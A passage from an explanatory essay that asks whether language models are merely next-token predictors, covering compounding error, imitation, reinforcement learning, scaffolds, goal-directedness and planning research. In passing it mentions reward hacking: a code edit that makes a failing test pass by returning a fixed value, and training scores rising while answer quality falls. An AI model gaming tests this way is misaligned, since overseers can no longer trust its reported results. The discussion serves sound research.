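With e = 0.01, this gives 37% for n = 100 tokens and about 0.004% for n = 1,000. LeCun concludes in the slides that language models that generate one token after another "are doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He used the word "doomed" again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

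Even if its assumptions hold, the formula limits task length only for a given error rate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to 50%. This is about 69 steps when e is 1% and about 693 when e is 0.1%, so a small gain in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9% per step, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

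In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists the argument's assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and nothing repairs an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

The assumption about repair matters most. If an answer leaves the correct set only when no continuation can end well, errors are unrecoverable by definition. But then e excludes every slip the model could still correct, and there is no reason to think it is near 1%. If e includes those slips, 1% may be realistic, but the formula ignores the corrections. Miranda suggests a model in which a run can return to the right track after an error, with probability r at each step. Over a long run, the chance of being on track then settles at r/(r + e). With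 e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%, whether the run lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems but reports no results.

Tool feedback is a source of such repairs. If a coding agent's bad edit makes a test fail, the model's next command can reverse the edit. The final program may be correct even though the record of the run contains a wrong command. The test's error message also changes the probabilities of everything that follows, so the steps aren't independent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) doesn't account for this. It assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and suggests measuring error in code by counting failed tests. That may suit a program written in one pass, but a coding agent's later edits are meant to reduce the number of failed tests.

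LeCun could reply that a model with a checker attached counts as a redesign. In the same interview, he acknowledged that systems can generate many answers and select the best, but objected that this wastes computation. His argument would then still apply to a model that writes without checks, but against an agent it would only be an objection to the amount of computation used. Feedback also has limits, because tests catch only the errors they test for and an agent can't unsend an email.

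*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) offers another reply, arguing that errors cluster in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. This helps if a longer answer doesn't contain proportionally more decisions, because the extra tokens then add almost no risk. Clustering doesn't help by itself. If a hundred tokens include five real decisions, each with a 20% chance of error, the average error rate is still 1% and the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

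Independence can also fail because earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then changed some of the model's earlier answers to wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100. This happened even with models of more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history had no errors. The effect resembles self-delusion, since a history full of errors is evidence of a careless writer, whose next answer is probably wrong too.

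Models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning first did not have this problem, even when the entire history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have favoured getting the answer right over continuing the pattern, or that removing the models' earlier reasoning from the text may have helped. Deleting the history also helped models without such training, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

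### When the answer gives itself away

In his formula, LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict each token fairly well. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where the model hasn't learned to do this. Several paths lead out from a central point like the spokes of a wheel. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections between points, the start at the centre, and a goal at the end of one path. It has to output the points along the path from start to goal. The easy solution is to begin at the goal, trace the connections back to the centre, and output the points in reverse order.

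In ordinary training, called teacher-forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer given all the correct earlier tokens. This makes most of the task trivial. To predict the fourth point, the model only has to find the third in the list and copy the point connected to it, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first step out from the centre requires knowing which path leads to the goal. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn the full solution only from that one token, and a partly correct method earns no credit because it still picks the wrong path.

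The models learned 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones of the same shape. They found the goal about 49% of the time with two paths, 20% with five and 9% with ten. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training them to write the path backwards, from goal to start, brought accuracy close to 100%. Another fix hid the correct answer during training, so the model had to work out the whole path from the list. With this fix, the largest model, GPT-2 Large, solved four of the six kinds of graph, but the smaller models failed on nearly all of them. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, notes that this fix did not work consistently.

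This problem differs from LeCun's, in which many small errors add up. Here, the model failed at the first step, but when given the correct one, it completed even 40-step paths with hardly any loss of accuracy. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore argue that software which checks for errors and backtracks could help with compounding errors but not with this failure, because the model never learned the plan. That seems slightly too strong. With two paths, software that could detect a dead end would try the other one. But trial and error soon becomes impractical, since ten such choices in a row, with five options each and no feedback until the end, allow nearly ten million combinations.

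It is also unclear how far the result extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test models larger than GPT-2 Large, which was small even in 2024, and they don't know whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They suspect it affects stories, where an author has to know the ending before writing the beginning. A model that writes out its reasoning could also avoid the failure by tracing the path back from the goal before it answers.

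### Prediction, or other people's records?

None of these failures comes from producing one token at a time. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, the chain rule of probability guarantees that every distribution over sequences, including the behaviour of an ideal actor, has a next-token predictor that can reproduce it. So the fact that a system only predicts the next token does not show that it must act badly.

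Compounding error isn't specific to prediction either. An accountant with a 1% chance of making a mistake that can't be fixed on each of a hundred entries would also finish correctly 37% of the time. The path-finding failure is the most likely to be specific to prediction, or at least to training on correct prefixes. It would presumably remain if the correct answers came from the model itself, though the same training works well when the answer is written in reverse.

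Learning only from other actors' records causes self-delusion, predictor-policy incoherence and drift away from familiar situations. Those actors knew things that the model doesn't, made later choices that it wouldn't make, and rarely got into the trouble that its own mistakes cause. More records of the same kind won't fix self-delusion or incoherence, and they reduce drift only by making the model's mistakes rarer. The model needs data on what happens when it acts, which developers now obtain mainly through reinforcement learning.

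## How is a predictor turned into something that acts?

A developer can get useful actions out of a predictor in four ways: train it with reinforcement learning, have it imitate someone competent, ask it which actions usually come before a good result, or use its forecasts to compare possible actions. Current agents combine several of these.

### Imitating someone in the text

A base model can act by imitation without further training. The developer gives it a text in which someone is about to act, the model predicts what that person would do, and the scaffold carries out the predicted action.

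*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains why this can work. People write with beliefs and aims that the training text doesn't record, and a model that estimates them from the text so far will predict the next words better. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a passage about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When the passage described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

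Andreas also ran a small experiment with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one unnamed author. After training a small network on 10,000 articles, Andreas could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. Setting that state to its average for authors who believe only A made the network produce statements from A 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, since one article may contradict the next, but it can write as any of the three types of author.

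*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a similar argument with a different analogy. A base model can simulate a character who has goals without having goals itself, just as a physics engine can simulate a bird without being a bird.

Imitation copies people's faults along with their skill. A model that predicts a grandmaster's chess moves well will also predict the blunders, whereas a program trained to win learns to avoid them. Which character the model imitates also partly depends on chance. Andreas imagines a model that has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". After that, a plausible continuation has to come from someone who believes that rutabagas are sentient.

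### Asking for a good result

A developer can also specify the result they want instead of describing a competent person. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built the Decision Transformer on this idea. Its training data are records of good and bad play, with three entries for each step: the total reward still to come, the situation, and the action. The model learns to predict each action from everything before it. In a new game, the user enters a high total, and the program carries out the predicted action and subtracts each reward from the total as it arrives. On Atari video games and simulated robots, the Decision Transformer matched or beat the leading methods of the time for learning from fixed records. It can also do better than the players in its data. For example, a model trained only on random wandering can pick out the steps that belonged to short routes.

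The method fails when good results came from luck. By Bayes' rule, the model chooses actions in proportion to

P(action | result) ∝ P(action) × P(result | action)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the records come from people who chose between a certain $50 and a lottery ticket that pays $100 one time in ten. Everyone who ended up with $100 had bought a ticket, so P(ticket | $100) = 1. If the user asks for $100, the model always buys the ticket and earns $10 on average. The rule counts how often an action led to the requested result, and what happened the other nine times doesn't enter into it.

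Asking for $50 would give the right choice, but the user has to know in advance how much a player can reliably get. Researchers can also relabel each ticket in the records with its average result of $10, but that requires knowing which results were luck. The problem doesn't arise when an action always has the same result.

### Comparing possible futures

If the developer asks the predictor what will happen after each action, the scaffold can weight the possible results by their probabilities. It can then choose the action with the highest average payoff, which is the certain $50 rather than the lottery.

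The pure case is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its predictor considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight with each extra bit. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q)

The sum runs over all programs q that fit the observations so far. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(π, q) is the total reward π would collect up to some horizon if q were the real world.

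Suppose only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and AIXI has one action left. Their weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, so the shorter program has a probability of 0.8. If the shorter program is true, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 and pulling a lever gives nothing. If the longer one is true, the lever gives 10 and the button gives nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 for the button and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the lever, so AIXI pulls the lever, even though it predicts that the lever will probably give nothing. The predictor supplies the probabilities, and a separate rule selects the action. AIXI also avoids self-delusion, because it treats its actions as inputs to the programs and not as evidence about which program is true.

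No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to check every possible program. Practical versions use a learned predictor and examine only a limited number of futures, since even ten options at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ possible sequences. Searching also magnifies the predictor's errors. If the forecasts for a hundred worthless actions contain small random errors, the action with the highest forecast is the one with the largest error in its favour.

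Some language model agents do a modest search of this kind. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes Triframe, a scaffold METR uses in its tests. Before every action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. The ratings also come from a language model, so a proposal can get the highest rating even if it doesn't work.

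### Training on the model's own actions

Reinforcement learning makes the model's own high-scoring attempts more probable. Afterwards the program samples tokens as before, but the probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes how developers turn human rankings of answers into scores. With checkable rewards, a computer assigns the score without a human judge. It runs the tests on a piece of code, or checks a proof, and returns 1 or 0. For a coding agent, one such score can cover a whole sequence of commands.

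Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, whose policy is π0. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π0(x)) over the answers x that the new policy π gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and β sets how much a change costs. The best possible policy is

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

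where r(x) is the reward for answer x. To see why, one can rewrite the quantity above as a constant minus β × KL(π, π*). A divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Suppose the original model gives one answer to a question a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer 0.1, but the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the second answer's probability rises to 0.74/1.64, or about 0.45. Always giving the second answer would earn a reward of 1, but the penalty would be larger, leaving a total of −0.15, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged model and 0.25 for the optimum. With β = 0.1, the second weight becomes 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and the second answer's probability exceeds 0.999.

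Training on text and training on rewards therefore have different effects, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) illustrates. In one experiment, a small Llama model learned school mathematics from worked solutions, only about one in twenty of which had long reasoning. Imitating these solutions improved its accuracy until progress stalled. Reinforcement learning then made long solutions steadily more probable, until the model consistently gave long, correct ones. The paper's hypothesis is that training first brings out what the examples already contained and only later goes beyond them.

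Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. Training is like telling the model that its answer will be good. The penalty keeps the optimum from putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, however improbable they were as text. If rewards are only 0 or 1, then as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the original model's distribution restricted to answers that score 1. In that limit, for a single answer with a fixed score, reinforcement learning and asking for a good result have the same ideal solution.

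The Bayesian reading describes where training should end up, but not whether it gets there. Suppose the right answer has a prior probability of one in a billion. With β = 0.04, the formula raises it to nearly 99%, but a model that learns from its own attempts would almost certainly never produce that answer, so there would be nothing to reward. The reading also fits poorly when an agent's results depend partly on luck. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, a Bayesian update on the whole run would make both the purchase and the winning draw more probable, but training can change only the probability of the purchase.

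A reward also isn't evidence in the ordinary sense, because it can be wrong about what people want. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reviews earlier studies of training on human preferences, which found that the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. Checkable rewards reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In the example of the online shop whose basket should have cost 30, an edit that returned 30 for every basket would have made the failing test pass.

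### What acting costs in prediction

If training moves probability towards rewarded answers, the model should become a worse predictor of ordinary text. In the example with β = 0.1, the tuned model assigns 0.04% probability to an answer that people write 90% of the time.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured this loss. They compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned on human preferences, using nine collections of text that ranged from Wikipedia to chat conversations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The tuned versions did consistently worse, even on the kind of chat data the tuning was meant to suit. Training both versions further on each collection didn't remove the gap. They also had Llama 2 guess the last word of a story passage. The smaller base model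 made 7.6 wrong guesses on average before the right one, and its tuned version made 10.0. For the larger model, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6. So tuning had changed how the model ranked the candidate words, as well as its confidence in them.

The tuned models were far more predictable on their own output, where their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues generated a hundred answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about sixty of them. They call these recurring passages anchor spans and propose that they serve as an outline. To write something long and coherent, a model has to predict what it will write later, so it keeps to continuations it can predict. A model that predicts other people's documents, however, has to preserve all the uncertainty in them. Li and colleagues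 conclude that a model of fixed size must give up some of one ability to gain the other.

The evidence that these models lose accuracy is good, but the explanation is more speculative. The experiments show that recurring phrases accompany tuning, but not that a long answer would become incoherent without them. A model could also predict in one context and act in another, if it were large enough to do both well.

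Later work shows that reinforcement learning need not make a model worse at predicting text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewarded a model for predicting the next token correctly after written reasoning, and the model's next-token accuracy rose. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) found a smaller benefit from that method, which did not substantially beat the base model in its comparison, but the paper's own variant did improve prediction. What the training rewards seems to matter more than whether it uses rewards. Neither experiment settles whether one model can be excellent at both predicting and acting, because neither also trained its model as an agent and then measured both abilities.

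### Is it "just a next-token predictor"?

The label is true of how the software works. The dispute is about what follows from that.

In an Astral Codex Ten essay comparing a model's prediction of tokens with the brain's prediction of sense data, Scott Alexander argues that calling a model a predictor confuses the task that shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but somebody solving an equation isn't thinking about having children. He cites a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude predicts the end of a line of text. They found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line as curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training the model on prediction produced a geometric mechanism that would be hard to guess from the name of the task.

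The best-known opposing view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". On this account, meaning requires a speaker who intends to communicate something. Readers supply the meaning of a model's text themselves, because people can hardly help interpreting fluent text as somebody's message. Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated the point with a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders. After listening for long enough, it can imitate one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a stick is.

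Alexander's distinction between levels doesn't fully answer this. One can still ask what connects the mechanism that prediction builds, however elaborate, to bears and sticks, and Alexander puts off discussing the difference between tokens and sensations. Andreas replies more directly that text carries traces of its writers' intentions and that a good predictor picks them up. In one study that Andreas discusses, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to indicate with 92% accuracy whether the reviewer was pleased, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by setting that unit by hand. Bender's side can answer that pleased and displeased reviewers use different words, so the unit may track only word patterns, and that the network has never used any of the products.

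That answer works less well for a coding agent. The error message it reads comes from a program that actually failed, and training has made its commands depend on whether programs run. In terms of the story, the octopus can now build the weapon and test it. The agent's words are connected to the world only through what its tools report. This adds little to its grasp of words like "sour" or "grief", but "without any reference" is too strong for "file" and "test".

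"Next-token predictor" also describes the trained system less well than it used to. A chess program that learned by playing against itself may output a probability for each possible move, but nobody would call it a next-move predictor. After enough reinforcement learning, a language model's probabilities are closer to a policy for choosing actions than to a forecast of what someone would write. Knowing how a system was trained still helps predict its mistakes. METR saw GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex, end many fully automated tests by offering further help, although there was no user. That habit makes sense for a model trained for conversation. Finding out whether the system has goals requires experiments, whether or not we call it a predictor.

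### How much comes from the scaffold?

Researchers can vary the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, or vary the model while keeping the scaffold fixed. They get very different results depending on which models and scaffolds they compare.

Switching to a newer generation of model has had very large effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected figures on programming tasks, in which replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the success rate from 49.0% to 73.2%. Across three scaffolds, Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The change was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in the official scaffold. GPT-6 Astra, released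 less than two months after GPT-5.6, reached 62.7% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The same games also show how much a scaffold can hold a model back. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a scaffold that favours its models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. Its best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and its score at the "low" setting for reasoning effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. Training explains part of the gain, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept in the text, so they had learned to rely on what the official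 scaffold deleted.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make the strongest case for the importance of the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 8.5 to 13.0 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0. But they chose comparable models, and their weakest scaffold lacked retries and any way to recover from errors. They limit their claim to such models on long tasks, and within those limits it seems right.

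Engineering beyond a basic scaffold may add little. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler scaffolds on tasks that agents do without human help. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a bare loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that people normally use these products interactively, which its tests don't measure.

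Other comparisons found bigger gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in the best scaffold than in the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so its design may not be the reason it did worse. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

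A scaffold may perform well partly because it suits the model. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own software than in the benchmark's general scaffold, and suggests that Anthropic had trained the model for those tools. The comparison used only ten scenarios. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), no scaffold was best for every model, and GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all four.

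Many of these differences are hard to tell from chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by as much as 0.267, but that was four tasks out of fifteen, and the noise in a single run was about half as large. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, mostly within the margin of error. But one scaffold used about forty times as many tokens per solved task as another with the same model, though the scaffolds may count tokens slightly differently.

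In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) pooled nearly 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks and could not tell whether models or scaffolds made more difference to overall scores. But they estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score while solving different tasks, so a firm that needs a particular job done has to test the combination of model and scaffold it plans to use.

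## Do language models pursue goals and make plans?

Language models act on goals given in a prompt, and recent ones can work out long plans. There is much less evidence that they have goals of their own.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some goal explains what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The goal alone doesn't say how competent the system is. The observer therefore considers every level of success the system could have and, for each level, takes the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the success rate. Entropy is the standard measure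 of randomness, so they call the score maximum-entropy goal-directedness:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(D | x) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and E is the average over the choices it makes. D is a decision, x is what the system observes before deciding, and k is the number of options. The sum is over all the system's decisions, and the maximum is over the observer's candidate policies π′.

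In their example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate that best fits its choices is a cheese-seeking mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. This candidate gives the mouse's actual choices an average log probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0. Scores add up over decisions, so after 24 trials at 0.19 each, the choices are typically about a hundred times as probable under the cheese-seeking candidate as under random guessing.

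The score is always zero for an outcome the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices aren't random.

MEG compares how well the goal predicts behavior with how well chance does, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared the goal with a simple mechanical rule. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly therefore gets the highest possible MEG score for a system with two options, even though a one-line rule predicts its behavior just as well. The score also doesn't show whether the mouse misses the cheese 20% of the time because it sees badly or because it isn't very interested.

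### Using less skill than it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and compute it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full skill − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's measured skills would allow 17 cm. If it actually builds a 16 cm tower, it scores 0.5. A model that does as well as its skills allow scores 1, even if it is clumsy.

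In the experiment, models gave commands in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked. Each reading had a typical error of 10%, but averaging sixteen readings would cut that to a quarter of its size. The researchers first gave each model the sub-tasks separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then used the model's estimation errors to simulate how tall a tower it would build if it always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. Harder tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the software replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

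Most models did not make full use of their skills, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but when it also had to work out which towers to build, it did no better than the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something more general than stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results stayed well below what its skills allowed.

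These models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current agents. A low score for directedness towards the tower also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goal-directedness in general. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, and if it stops measuring early, it could be following that training instead of the prompt.

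### Planning with blocks

For years, the standard evidence that language models can't plan came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In their main test, Blocksworld, a model must produce a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another, and a program checks every move. In a disguised version, the researchers replace the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. A conventional planning program solves this version just as easily because the underlying problem is the same, but a model that relies on familiar phrases about stacking blocks should fail.

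*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, far fewer than people did, and almost none of the disguised ones. When it was asked to track the state of the blocks step by step, its score on the disguised problems rose only to 9%. The researchers suggested that the models matched patterns instead of working from an internal model of the blocks.

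A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and over half the disguised ones. It solved only 24% of the problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this 27% of the time but usually produced a full plan.

Those results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly written problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. In results updated in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best of three conventional planners.

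| System | Problems | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 with 3–5 blocks | 35% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 with 3–5 blocks | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 600 with 3–5 blocks | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 360 in eight domains | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 in eight domains | 68% | 64% |
| Best conventional planner | 360 in eight domains | 65% | 65% |

Names still matter, but not very much for the best model. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised famous puzzles from their structure in four of the eight domains, which might explain its score on disguised problems. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 under ordinary names. Weaker models depend more on the names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld terms a few at a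 time, and a model's success rate fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40% with all renamed.

The conventional planners still need far less computation, often only seconds on one processor. This difference bears on usefulness rather than agency. The results show that a model trained to predict text, and then trained further to reason, can find a long sequence of steps to a goal that someone else has set. They don't show whether it plans ahead when nobody has asked it to.

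### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the second line without a plan and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

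The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that respond to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. This was only suggestive, because a feature can be active without affecting anything. The researchers therefore intervened inside the model, a do() operation, by changing the features and observing the output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led to "habit".

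They could also insert a word that the model would not have chosen. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With a feature for "green" switched on at the line break, it changed the whole line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the same change had an effect only when made at the line break, where a plan for the line would have to be.

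This is good evidence that producing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan had suspected that ordinary training would fail on stories whose author must know the ending before writing the beginning, and a couplet is a very small case of the same problem. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their method missed it.

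A model can plan a line of poetry without having a goal about the world. Poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a model that predicts poetry well should represent the coming rhyme before it predicts the words leading up to it. Pretraining rewards this, but never rewards the model for making a poem turn out a particular way. To link the finding to an agent's goals, researchers would have to find a representation of, say, "all tests pass" that is active before the agent gives its commands, and show that changing it changes the commands.

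### Must a capable agent model its world?

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to Sutton's complaint that language models don't predict what will happen. According to the theorem, the policy of any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals contains a recoverable model of its environment, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

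The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Its rules must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must have at least two actions and choose between them without randomness. It must also handle goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's policy, then

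|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. So agents that can pursue longer goals must contain more accurate models.

The proof works by making the agent bet on outcomes. The mouse on the icy floor in Kenton and colleagues' example ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75. An experimenter who doesn't know this number could give the mouse a goal that it can meet in two ways. The mouse must try to go right from the middle 100 times, and its first move commits it to ending up on the right either at most k times or more than k times. A competent mouse bets on "more than k" if k is 50 and on "at most k" if k is 90, and it switches when k is close to 75. The experimenter can estimate the probability from the switching point without watching where the mouse ends up.

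Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it only has to get the right result on its next step. Whether a language model is exempt depends on which goals the whole system can reach, so outputting one token at a time doesn't automatically exempt it.

Language model agents violate two of the conditions, since they sample their outputs at random and see only the files they open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies and partly hidden environments, although the guarantee for random policies is weaker and requires δ to be below one half. The other conditions are harder to meet. The rules of a coding agent's environment don't stay fixed, because other people edit the same files and websites change. Nobody has shown that an existing agent comes close to the best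 possible success rate on the required goals. Agents may not need to come that close in practice, because in a small simulation Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

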